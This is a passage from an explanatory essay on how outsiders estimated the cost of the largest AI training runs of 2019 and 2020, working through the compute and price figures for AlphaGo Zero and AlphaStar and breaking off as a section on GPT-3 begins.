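# What the largest AI training runs of 2019 and 2020 cost, and how the estimates shaped forecasts of AI spending

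## How the cost of a training run is estimated

A training run is one continuous process of fitting a machine-learning model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what output the model gives for each input. The numbers start out random. The developer's software feeds in an example, measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this for millions or billions of examples. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, likens the process to trial and error on a massive scale. Processing so many examples takes a lot of computing power, which costs money. A developer may make many runs while working on a model. The final run produces the published version, and people who say that a model "cost" so many millions usually mean that run alone.

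In 2019 and 2020 the largest training runs, such as those for DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, became expensive enough that people outside the companies took an interest in their cost, including forecasters who wanted to know how soon anyone could afford much bigger runs. The companies seldom published the cost, so outsiders estimated it from what the technical papers revealed. Their estimates for a single run can differ by a factor of twenty.

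### Why developers seldom publish a price

Developers often have no bill for a training run that they could publish. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), most developers of the largest models either own their chips, and so receive no invoice for a single run, or rent them in bulk under private contracts. Google's costs are even harder to estimate because it trains on its own accelerator chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit), which it rents out but has never sold, so the chip has no purchase price. For the third-generation TPU, Cottier and colleagues had to choose a value between an estimated manufacturing cost of about $2,600 and the roughly $10,700 that a comparable chip from another maker would have cost.

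Companies also choose to disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of how much AI developers disclose, lists training data and training compute among the subjects they are least open about. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may be due to the indicators and companies added in the 2025 edition. Spending figures can become public for reasons that have little to do with research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents the companies filed to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Those figures cover each company's research computing over a period of months and don't give the price of any single run.

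### Chips, hours and FLOP

Estimators measure the size of a run in two units. The first is the chip-hour, which is one accelerator chip, either a GPU (graphics processing unit) or a TPU, in use for one hour. A thousand chips running for a thousand hours use a million chip-hours.

The second unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of them in a run. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay, Scott Alexander gives about 10²³ for GPT-3, a one followed by 23 zeros. (FLOP per second, often written FLOP/s, is a speed, and confusing it with the total is an easy mistake to make.)

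Utilization is the share of a chip's advertised peak speed that training achieves. It falls below 100 percent because the chip spends part of its time waiting, for instance for data from memory or from other chips. Utilization is hard for outsiders to learn, and careful people assume quite different values. The research group Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) applied 35 percent to every system it covered and warned that the available information is often unreliable. Denain and Wu use a range of 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training on one recent Nvidia chip, the H800, which has weaker memory and networking than the related H100.

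### Two formulas

If a developer has disclosed how many chips it used and for how long, the estimate takes one line:

cost = number of chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Cottier and colleagues estimated training costs from historical cloud rental rates. They matched each model's chip and publication date to a price from the cloud provider its developer most likely used. They assumed that Google's laboratories used Google Cloud and that OpenAI used Microsoft Azure.

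Many papers omit the number of chips or the hours. Epoch AI found that enough information to estimate the total computation is more often available, and in that case a longer formula applies:

cost = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Everything before the final multiplication is a way of recovering the missing chip-hours.

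The FLOP total may itself be an estimate. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models pass a threshold of training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the clearest public instructions for estimating that compute. One of the two methods they accept, which works for many large language models, is to multiply six by the number of parameters and by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the corrections. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Papers on language models often state the parameter and token counts, so an outsider can do the same calculation.

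The shortcut works less well for a system that learns a game by playing against itself, since much of the computation goes into producing the games. Under the Commission's rule, the total includes the computation used to generate all of a developer's privately generated data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes failed experiments and tests of the finished model.

The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed, and utilization, a rearrangement of the second cost formula. Converting the result into a price requires the same utilization figure. The Commission describes a language model that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, assumes 50 percent utilization, and arrives at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A reader who converted that total back into chip-hours at 25 percent would get about 730,000, twice the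 true number, and any price based on it would double too. Developers don't have exact figures either, and the Commission allows them an error of 30 percent either way on their own training compute.

### A worked example

A hypothetical training run requires 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP and uses chips with a peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 50 percent utilization, each chip performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ per hour, so the run takes one million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $2 million. If the developer had said that it used 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours (about six weeks), multiplying the chips, hours and hourly price would have given the same answer without the utilization figure.

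Now change the two figures that an outsider is most likely to be guessing:

| Utilization | $1 per chip-hour | $2 per chip-hour | $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| 25 percent | $2 million | $4 million | $8 million |

Halving the utilization doubles the estimated cost, as does doubling the price, and errors in the two multiply. The highest estimate in the table is eight times the lowest, although both are for the same computation. The range for real estimates is somewhat narrower. Denain and Wu allow $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15 to 35 percent utilization, and their most expensive combination costs 4.7 times as much as the cheapest. To account for this range, they draw 50,000 random combinations and report the spread of the results.

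Manufacturers publish a chip's peak speed, but the figure depends on how many digits the chip carries in each calculation. For the H800, Denain and Wu use 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format and 1,513 trillion in an 8-bit one. The 8-bit figure is about 50% higher, so picking the wrong format skews the estimate even if every other input is right.

### What "cost" can mean

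Two people can agree on every figure so far and still report different costs, because "cost" has at least five meanings in this literature. The same hypothetical run of 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours has a different cost under each meaning.

- The list price is the public hourly rate for renting the chips from a cloud provider, before discounts. At $2 an hour the run costs $2 million.
- Discounted rental is what a large customer pays after negotiating or committing to a long contract. At $1.20 an hour the run costs $1.2 million.
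- Amortized cost is the part of the hardware's purchase price that belongs to this run, according to how much of the hardware's useful life or value the run uses up. If each chip, with its share of the servers and network, cost $20,000 and lasts 20,000 hours, the run uses a twentieth of it, or $1 million in all before electricity.
- Acquisition cost is the full price of buying the hardware, here $20 million. The developer still has the chips afterwards.
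- All-in project cost adds earlier experiments, failed runs, data and salaries to the final run. If experiments took as many chip-hours again, and staff and data came to $1 million, the project cost $3 million on the amortized basis.

So the run costs anything from $1 million to $20 million, and nobody has made an arithmetical mistake.

I chose those proportions to resemble real ones.

Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on cloud rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as amortized ones. They estimated that the hardware for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost $800 million to buy, while the amortized cost, including electricity, was $40 million.

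All-in cost is the hardest of the five to estimate. Cottier and colleagues assume that a whole project uses 1.2 to 4 times the computation of its final run. For the four models they studied closely, they attribute 29 to 49 percent of the total cost to research staff, including the staff's shares in the company. They leave out the cost of acquiring data. Denain and Wu looked at whole companies and found a wider gap between the final runs and the total. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The two results are compatible, since a company's research budget also pays for work that never feeds into a released model.

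### Why a forecast of transformative AI needed the figure

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, circulated a long report on when transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution, might arrive. Cotra announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines* as a draft, with many inputs not yet settled, and it became known as the biological anchors report. As Cotra explained in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the report uses the date when the computation to train a single transformative model becomes affordable as a stand-in for the date when transformative AI arrives. Cotra estimated how much computation such a model would take by comparison with the human brain and with evolution (the "biological anchors"), and the answers spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. According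 to Epoch AI's summary, the report then projected what developers could afford from the falling price of computation, better algorithms and a growing willingness to spend. Leaving algorithms aside, affordable computation in any year is the money someone will spend on a run multiplied by FLOP per dollar, the amount of computation a dollar buys after allowing for utilization. The spending projection therefore had to start from a dollar figure for the largest runs of the day. An error in that figure changes the result in the same proportion, and so does a mismatch between meanings of cost. In the worked example, a dollar of rental at list price buys 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Multiplying that by the $20 million acquisition cost instead of the $2 million rental bill would make the developer appear able to afford ten times the computation that the run performed.

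## AlphaGo Zero and the figure of 35 million dollars

AlphaGo Zero is a program that plays the board game Go, published in October 2017 by DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. It matters for the costs of 2019 and 2020 because hardly any larger training run was published in between. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, treated it as the largest AI experiment up to that time. GPT-3, in 2020, used at most about twice as much computation, and in Epoch AI's reconstruction of training costs, AlphaGo Zero remained the most expensive run for about four years. Anyone in 2020 who wanted to know what the most expensive run so far had cost therefore had to estimate the cost of AlphaGo Zero.

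Two sources give a figure of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, but they measure different things. A blogger derived the figure from the published paper in 2018, and that estimate is probably about four times too high. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gave the same figure in a remark that Wired reported in 2017.

### Where the computation went

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program that starts from random moves and learns only by playing against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which together take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play to a position the search has not yet examined, and a neural network evaluates that position once. The network then learns to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of the game, which makes the next round of searches stronger.

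DeepMind ran this process twice. The shorter run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games with a network of 20 blocks (a block is a group of layers). The longer run, which the $35 million estimate covers, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games with a network of 40 blocks. Adjusting the network's parameters took only 64 GPUs and 19 ordinary processors. At the blogger's rate of $0.31 an hour per GPU, using 64 GPUs for 40 days would cost about $19,000. Nearly all the expense came from using Google's TPUs to play the games.

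### The calculation of March 2018

The blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), estimates what an outsider would have paid to repeat the experiments on rented hardware. The number of machines that played the games is missing from the paper, so the blogger inferred it. For the three-day run the steps are:

1. 4.9 million games at an average of 211 moves make 1.03 billion moves.
2. At 0.4 seconds a move, they take 414 million seconds, or about 114,900 hours, on one machine.
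3. To finish in 72 hours, DeepMind would have needed about 1,595 machines.
4. At 4 TPUs per machine, that is 6,380 TPUs.
5. At $6.50 per TPU-hour, 6,380 TPUs for 72 hours cost $2,986,822.

The 72 hours are needed only to work out the number of machines. They don't affect the cost, since half as many machines running for twice as long would have cost the same.

For the 40-day run, the blogger used 29 million games and doubled the time per move to 0.8 seconds because the network had twice as many layers. That comes to 5.4 million TPU-hours and $35,354,222. The inputs are too rough to justify the last six digits.

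Some of the inputs have little effect on the estimate. The average of 211 moves is a guess based on ordinary Go games, and AlphaGo Zero's games may have been longer or shorter, since the program resigned most games once they were clearly lost. An average of 250 would raise the estimated cost by 18 percent. The blogger also left out the games that Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used to test each new version of the network against the best one so far. They played 400 of these games after every 1,000 adjustments to the network, or about 1.2 million over the 40-day run, which would add 4 percent to the 29 million.

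The assumption that thinking time doubled is less certain. Silver and colleagues give 0.4 seconds per search for the larger network too, at least in the games they used to measure its strength. If the same hardware also needed only 0.4 seconds in self-play, the estimate would halve to $17.7 million. But the larger network needs about twice as much arithmetic per position, so a search that took the same time probably used more chips or fewer simulations.

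### 6,380 chips or 2,000

The number of TPUs per machine matters far more. The figure of four comes from the paper's description of the machine on which the finished program played its matches. Silver and colleagues contrast the program with AlphaGo Lee, the earlier version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and needed 48 TPUs to play. Some journalists took the four TPUs to be the training hardware, and Scientific American reported that the training "involved four TPUs". That cannot be right because, as the blogger pointed out, one machine taking 0.4 seconds a move could make only 648,000 moves in three days, enough for about 3,000 games.

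The blogger avoided that mistake but still assumed that every self-play machine had the same hardware as the match machine. *AlphaGo Zero*, a December 2017 post on the blog Modern Descartes, starts from nearly the same inputs: 5 million games, 250 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move. It assigns one TPU to each game in progress instead of four, and arrives at roughly 2,000 TPUs for the three-day run. According to a one-sentence footnote, Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and one of the paper's authors, confirmed the number. No other source for the confirmation has turned up, but it is the only evidence on this point attributed to someone who would have known.

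With 2,000 TPUs, the three-day run costs $936,000 at the same hourly rate. Scaling down the 40-day run in the same proportion reduces its cost from $35.4 million to about $11 million. Huang's reported confirmation does not cover the longer run, however, and DeepMind may have used a different number of chips for it. A larger number is quite possible, since AlphaZero, the successor that DeepMind announced that December, generated its games on 5,000 TPUs.

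Both counts also assume that a TPU, or a group of four, works on one game at a time. A single search takes 0.4 seconds, but a chip that switched between several games could get through more moves than that figure suggests. The Modern Descartes post describes playing eight games in parallel as the simplest way to keep a TPU busy, but it also explains why DeepMind would prefer to have the chip examine several positions from one game. If DeepMind did run several games on each chip, even the count of 2,000 is too high.

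### What $6.50 an hour rented

The games almost certainly ran on first-generation TPUs. Epoch AI states this, and Silver and colleagues cite Google's technical description of the first-generation chip when they mention their TPUs. AlphaZero's 5,000 self-play TPUs were also first-generation.

The blogger charged $6.50 an hour for each of the four TPUs in a machine, or $26 per machine-hour. But that price was for a different product, which Google began renting to the public in February 2018, four months after the AlphaGo Zero paper came out. According to AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018), $6.50 bought an hour of one "Cloud TPU", a unit containing four chips with a combined peak speed of up to 180 trillion operations per second. If one Cloud TPU can stand in for one four-chip machine, the machine should be priced at $6.50 an hour, and the 40-day run costs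 $8.8 million.

Applying both corrections, the smaller number of chips and the lower price per chip, gives an estimate of about $2.8 million. Whether the run could have cost that little depends on how much arithmetic it took, because a rented chip can't exceed its peak speed.

### Two counts of the computation

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis from 2018, tracks the training compute of well-known AI systems from 2012 onwards in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The analysis gives a figure of around 1,800 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. This is consistent with its headline figure, a 300,000-fold increase since the image-recognition system AlexNet, which took 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* misstated the unit, giving the number as "around 1800 PFLOP/s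 a day", which describes something like a speed instead of a total.

Later estimators used a FLOP count about twice as high. Epoch AI put the cost of the run at $1.5 million and assumed that a dollar bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which implies a total of 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

An outsider can check this from the design of the network. The 40 blocks contain 80 main layers. Each layer computes 256 numbers for each of the 361 points on the board, and each of those numbers takes 2,304 multiplications and about as many additions (a patch of 3 by 3 points, with 256 numbers at each point). So:

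- one layer takes 361 × 256 × 2,304 × 2 = 4.3 × 10⁸ FLOP;
- one evaluation of a position, with 80 layers, takes 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP;
- one move, with 1,600 evaluations, takes 5.5 × 10¹³ FLOP;
- 29 million games of 211 moves take 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Adjusting the parameters adds only about 0.2 percent. The total matches the higher count. It is somewhat too high, since a simulation that reaches the end of a game doesn't need the network, but only a large number of such simulations would halve the total.

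OpenAI's lower figure is broadly consistent with this, because the two counts differ by a factor of about two and OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two to three. Its analysis includes worked examples for eleven systems but none for AlphaGo Zero, so it's hard to tell which input was different.

### Checking the prices against the arithmetic

An estimator can use a FLOP total to work out the utilization that each price implies. The table uses the higher FLOP count and the published peak speed of a Cloud TPU.

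| Assumptions for the 40-day run | Cost | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Four TPUs per game, $6.50 for each (the 2018 estimate) | $35.4 million | 9 percent |
| Scaled to 2,000 TPUs in the three-day run, $6.50 for each | $11.1 million | 30 percent |
| Four TPUs per game, $6.50 for all four | $8.8 million | 38 percent |
| Scaled to 2,000 TPUs in the three-day run, $6.50 for every four | $2.8 million | 120 percent |

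The last row is impossible on rented Cloud TPUs unless OpenAI's lower count is correct, in which case it requires 56 percent utilization. DeepMind may well have managed with 2,000 chips, but those chips were a different type with a different peak speed, so the rental price of a Cloud TPU is a poor guide to what an hour on one of them was worth.

The original $35.4 million is possible, but it implies that the hardware sat idle most of the time. The two middle rows are close to the 35 percent utilization that Epoch AI assumes for every system. Starting from the FLOP total instead, with 35 percent utilization and $6.50 per Cloud TPU-hour, gives about $9.5 million. So an outsider paying list price in early 2018 would probably have spent around $10 million on the 40-day run. The blogger set out to estimate this cost, and the main error was treating the price of four chips as the price of one.

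### The hardware that Hassabis priced

The Wired article appeared before the blog post. As Epoch AI quotes it, Hassabis said that AlphaGo Zero was "trained on hardware that cost the company as much as $35 million". The wording describes an acquisition cost, the price of buying the hardware, whereas the blogger's $35.4 million is the list price of renting hardware for 40 days.

If both figures were correct, 40 days of rent would have covered the full purchase price of the machines. Cloud providers charge a margin, but not nearly that much. AI Impacts calculated that renting one Cloud TPU continuously for about three years would cost $171,000. The blogger's estimate implies about 5,700 TPUs over the 40 days, and dividing $35 million among them gives a purchase price of roughly $6,200 each. A customer would therefore have had to pay $171,000 over three years to rent something that cost Google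 $6,200. Correct figures for the rent and the purchase price should have been far apart, so their agreement is, if anything, a reason to doubt one of them. Epoch AI also thought the match was probably a coincidence, although it dated the blogger's estimate to 2020, when the post reached the front page of the discussion site Hacker News.

The run's amortized cost would be only part of the $35 million. Epoch AI assumed that DeepMind also used the TPUs for other work of about the same size as AlphaGo Zero, and concluded that the run cost at least half of the $35 million, or about $17 million. This seems too high. In its main calculations, Epoch AI assumes that a developer replaces its hardware after two years. The 40-day run took up 5.5 percent of that time, so its share of the cost would be $1.9 million. This is between Epoch AI's own estimate of $1.5 million and the $2.8 million that Cotra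 and a colleague, Davidson, had estimated from the training compute.

The purchase price is also uncertain. Epoch AI found the Wired report relatively untrustworthy because it gives no direct source, but still gave its claim significant weight. A few months after the report, OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero at the top of its chart and wrote that it believed the largest training runs used hardware that cost "in the single digit millions of dollars" to buy, which is hard to reconcile with $35 million.

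The disputed chip count may explain part of the gap. The nearest available guide to the price of an earlier TPU is Cottier and colleagues' range for a third-generation one, $2,600 to $10,700. At those prices, 2,000 chips would cost $5 million to $21 million, and OpenAI's remark fits the low end. About 5,700 chips would cost $15 million to $61 million, a range that includes Hassabis's figure. Hassabis may also have counted servers, networking and the hardware for earlier experiments. The $35 million is therefore mild evidence that DeepMind had more than 2,000 TPUs available, but it doesn't show how many the run used.

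Another hardware figure, $25 million, is usually given as the price of a single AlphaGo Zero system with its four TPUs. People who repeat it cite a news story by Elizabeth Gibney in Nature, published on 18 October 2017. That is far too much for four TPUs, which would cost about $43,000 even at the top of Cottier and colleagues' range. $25 million would be a plausible price for thousands of chips, so the figure is more likely another estimate for the training hardware that Hassabis was talking about, which someone later attached to the machine that played the matches. Like the $35 million, it is a purchase price and not the cost of a training run.

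## AlphaStar and the confusion over what counts as one TPU

AlphaStar is a program that plays the real-time strategy video game StarCraft II. DeepMind announced a first version in January 2019 and published the final one in Nature that October. Its cost should have been easier to estimate than AlphaGo Zero's, because DeepMind disclosed how many TPUs it used and for how many days. But "TPU" can mean a single chip or a board of four, and DeepMind didn't say which when it gave the number. Outsiders were also confused about how many copies of the program DeepMind had trained at once. Their estimates of the computation range from 6 × 10²² to 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and their estimates of the cost from about $1 million to $244 million.

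### Twelve agents for 44 days

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the Nature paper by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes the final version of AlphaStar. DeepMind first trained networks to imitate recorded human games, then improved them by having them play in a "league". The league had twelve agents, meaning networks that were still learning. By the end it had almost 900 players, most of them frozen copies of those agents, saved during training to serve as opponents.

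Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each of the game's races. Another three, the main exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and six league exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. Only the main agents played people online, where they ranked above 99.8 percent of players. They improved partly by playing against the exploiters, so the cost of the run has to include all twelve.

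Each agent used 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days. The total is therefore:

12 agents × 32 TPUs × 44 days × 24 hours = 405,504 TPU-hours

### A board, a chip or a core

Google's third-generation hardware comes in nested units. The smallest is a core. A chip has two cores, and a board has four chips, or eight cores. Google rented out the board as a single "Cloud TPU v3" device, with an advertised peak speed of 420 trillion operations per second. The same 405,504 TPU-hours give very different amounts of computation depending on the unit (the table assumes 33 percent utilization):

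| Meaning of "TPU" | Peak FLOP per second | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chip | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ | 5.1 × 10²² FLOP |
| Core | 5.25 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP |

The methods section of the Nature paper makes it fairly clear that DeepMind meant boards. For each agent, sixteen programs called actors chose the moves in the practice games. Each actor ran on "a TPU v3 device with 8 TPU cores", so the actors used 128 cores in total. The learner, which adjusted the agent's parameters, used another 128. An agent therefore used 256 cores, or 32 boards of 8 cores each. Thirty-two chips would have only 64 cores, too few even for the learner.

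Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) reached the same result in *TStarBot-X*, converting DeepMind's description to 3,072 cores for the whole league, or 256 per agent. The Tencent researchers were trying to reproduce AlphaStar's methods with much less hardware, so they had a practical reason to get the comparison right.

### The correction of 2021

The question of what counts as one TPU came up on the discussion site LessWrong, in response to a 2021 post called *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. The post argued that the rapid growth in training compute that OpenAI had charted in 2018 had since stopped. Its evidence included an estimate of 2.02 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar, about the same as for AlphaGo Zero two years earlier. The poster explained the calculation in the comments. It assumed that 12 agents each trained for 44 days on 32 boards, and that each board could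 perform 420 trillion operations per second and ran at 33 percent utilization.

A commenter replied that the correct figure was 6 × 10²² and that the poster had "mixed up TPU chips and TPU boards". Dividing the poster's total by four gives 5.1 × 10²², so the commenter probably assumed a slightly faster chip, with a peak of about 125 trillion operations per second instead of 105. The correction was wrong because DeepMind's 32 TPUs were boards. If it had been right, it would have strengthened the post's argument, because AlphaStar would have used well under half as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, even by OpenAI's lower count.

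The poster did make a unit error elsewhere in the same comment. The calculation for Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 2,048 cores for 30 days, treats a core as a quarter of a board when it is an eighth, so the stated 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP should be about 9 × 10²². Google advertised just over 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) for a full "pod" of these boards, which has 2,048 cores. Counting a core as a quarter of a board would make the pod about twice that fast.

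The utilization figure is a weaker point in the AlphaStar estimate than the unit. The poster remembered 33 percent as a typical value but had no source at hand. It is difficult to count the arithmetic independently, but the Nature paper has enough detail for a rough minimum. Each learner processed about 50,000 game steps per second, or 2.3 × 10¹² steps for all twelve agents over 44 days. The network has 139 million parameters. At six operations per parameter per step, the rule of thumb for language models, training would take 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1 percent of the poster's total.

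The true number must be a good deal higher, because AlphaStar's network reads a list of up to 512 units and buildings at every step and reuses some of the same parameters for each of them. The rule of thumb ignores this reuse. Still, the gap is a hundredfold, so utilization could well have been below 33 percent. The estimate of 2.0 × 10²³ is best read as what the hardware could have done at ordinary efficiency. Utilization doesn't affect the dollar cost, since a cloud provider charges for the hours whether or not the chips are busy.

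### The rental price

Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU* page, as it stood in July 2020, lists the third-generation board at $8.00 an hour. A preemptible board, which Google could take back at any time for another customer, cost $2.40. Customers who committed to renting a group of connected boards got 37 percent off for one year and 55 percent off for three. The table applies these rates to both readings of "TPU":

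| Type of rental | Price per board-hour | Cost if TPUs are boards | Cost if TPUs are chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $8.00 | $3.24 million | $0.81 million |
| One-year commitment | $5.04 | $2.04 million | $0.51 million |
| Three-year commitment | $3.60 | $1.46 million | $0.36 million |
| Preemptible | $2.40 | $0.97 million | $0.24 million |

DeepMind used "TPU" to mean a board, so the list-price cost is $3.24 million. Cotra's 2020 figures for the run, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and about $1 million, imply a much lower price for compute.

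An outside customer would have had trouble getting any of the discounts for a single 44-day run. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing* guide, a customer with a commitment pays every month of the term even when the hardware is idle. A year's commitment for all 384 boards would have cost about $17 million, so the lower hourly rate makes sense only for a company with other work for them. Google rented preemptible boards as separate devices with no direct network connection between them, which would suit the actors, each of which needed only one board, but not the 128-core learners. With preemptible boards for the actors and list-price boards for the learners, the run would have cost about $2.1 million.

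The list-price figure appeared in the press within days of the Nature paper. In November 2019, The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* multiplied 384 eight-core TPUs by $8 an hour each and got a total of $3,244,032. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a machine-learning paper about reusing earlier training, gives the same figure in its appendix but calls the units "TPU v3 chips". The wrong name didn't affect the total, because the calculation used the $8 price of a four-chip board. Applying that price to each of the 1,536 chips would have given $13 million. The $35 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero resulted from the same mistake of charging the board price for each chip.

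The Register assumed that DeepMind got a steep discount. But DeepMind is a sister company of Google, so the amortized cost of the hardware is probably a better guide to what the run cost. Cottier and colleagues' range of $2,600 to $10,700 per chip is for this generation of TPU. At those prices, 1,536 chips would cost $4 million to $16 million. If the chips lasted two years, as Epoch AI assumes, 44 days of use would account for 6 percent of that cost, or $0.2 million to $1 million before electricity.

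### The 600 agents of January 2019

Before the Nature paper came out, people had only the announcement of the first version to go on, and it led to a much higher estimate. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that the league had run for 14 days "using 16 TPUs for each agent", and one of its charts numbered the agents up to 600. An early calculation on LessWrong took this to mean that 600 agents were training side by side by the end:

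600 agents × 16 boards × 14 days × 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 50 percent = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 50 percent allowed for the league's growth over the two weeks, although a commenter in the 2021 discussion thought it represented utilization. The result is twelve times the estimate for the final version, even though that version ran three times as long. The higher estimate put AlphaStar roughly on OpenAI's trend line, so anyone who accepted it would have concluded that the largest training runs were still growing as fast as before.

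The 2021 poster thought this was a misreading and that the agents trained one after another, with 16 TPUs working on each for only a six-hundredth of the 14 days. DeepMind's announcement partly supports this view. It describes new competitors branching off from existing ones at each stage, after which the originals were frozen. A frozen agent still serves as an opponent but is no longer trained, so it doesn't need its own 16 TPUs for the full two weeks.

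Taken literally, though, the poster's version puts the cost too low. It implies that each agent trained for 34 minutes and that the whole league used 5,376 TPU-hours, which would have cost $43,000. DeepMind described its system as supporting "a population of agents learning" from thousands of games at once, so several agents were presumably training at any given time.

The final version of AlphaStar trained twelve agents at a time and produced almost 900 numbered players, so a chart that goes up to 600 is not evidence that 600 agents trained in parallel. If the January league also trained twelve at a time, it would have used 64,512 TPU-hours, worth about $516,000 at the 2020 list price, and 3.2 × 10²² FLOP at 33 percent utilization. Twelve is a guess and may be too high, since the January version played only one of the three races.

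### An estimate of $244 million

The highest published figure for AlphaStar comes from *α^α-Rank* (Yang, Tutunov and colleagues, 2019), a paper about a method for ranking game-playing programs. Yang and colleagues wanted to show that the method needed unaffordable amounts of data, so they estimated the cost of training several well-known systems. They put AlphaStar at 52,425 petaflop/s-days, or 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and $244 million.

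The paper appeared online in September 2019, a month before DeepMind published the details of the final version of AlphaStar, and its FLOP count also seems to come from the 600-agent reading. Six hundred agents with 16 boards each, all running at peak speed for the full 14 days, would perform 56,448 petaflop/s-days, which is within 8 percent of the paper's figure.

Even that much computation would have cost only about $26 million on rented TPUs. Most of the remaining difference arises because Yang and colleagues priced an older Nvidia GPU, the K80. They give its peak speed as 5.6 trillion operations per second and its rental price as $0.90 an hour, so a dollar spent on K80s buys about an eighth as much peak computation as a dollar spent on third-generation TPUs. DeepMind didn't use K80s, and nobody trying to repeat the experiment in 2019 would have chosen them.

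The arithmetic is also inconsistent. At the stated speed and price, 52,425 petaflop/s-days on K80s would cost $202 million, not $244 million. The same table gives the running time on a single GPU as 1.3 million days, which would cost $28 million. The $244 million figure is therefore not evidence of what DeepMind spent or what anyone else would have had to spend.

### Costs outside the TPU bill

The $3.24 million covers only the TPUs, while the StarCraft matches ran on ordinary processors. For each agent, DeepMind ran 16,000 matches at once on the equivalent of about 150 processors with 28 cores each. That comes to 50,400 cores for twelve agents, a figure Han and colleagues also give. StarCraft takes far more work to simulate than Go because it is a commercial video game with hundreds of moving units.

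The CPUs could have added substantially to the bill. Google's pricing guide gives the example of a small virtual machine that costs $0.095 an hour and provides roughly one physical core. At that rate, 50,400 cores for 44 days would cost $5.1 million, more than the TPUs. But DeepMind used preemptible CPUs, which are cheaper. If the discount was 70 percent, as it was for preemptible TPUs, the CPUs would cost about $1.5 million and bring the total to $4.8 million. This estimate is rough because it applies an example price for one small machine to about 50,000 cores, but it suggests that the usual figure is about a third too low, even for the final run alone.

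Some other work is missing too. Before the league started, DeepMind trained the initial networks on 971,000 recorded human games, but Vinyals and colleagues don't report the hardware for this stage. DeepMind also ran many smaller experiments, removing or changing one part of the system at a time to see how much it mattered. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* says that its estimate leaves out evaluation and the tuning of settings, which usually takes many partial runs before the final one.

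According to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019), the final league started only from agents trained on human games, not from agents in earlier experiments. The 44-day run therefore excludes the January league, whose cost belongs in the all-in project total. That total also includes the salaries of a team that had been working on StarCraft since at least 2017, when DeepMind and the game's publisher released their research tools for it.

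## GPT-3 and the large language models just before it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or upcoming words in text. The largest grew from a few hundred million parameters in 2018 to 175 billion in 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3. Estimates of GPT-3's cost range from $2.8 million to $27.6 million. OpenAI published the amount of computation, so the estimates differ almost entirely over how fast the chips worked, what an hour on them cost, and which runs to include.

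### Language-model prices in April 2020

A month before GPT-3 came out, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that builds language models, published a short guide for people who had to budget for training them. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) (NLP is natural language processing) gives list-price costs for three sizes of BERT, a language model from Google, on 15 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia and books:

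| Parameters | One run | Two configurations, ten runs each |
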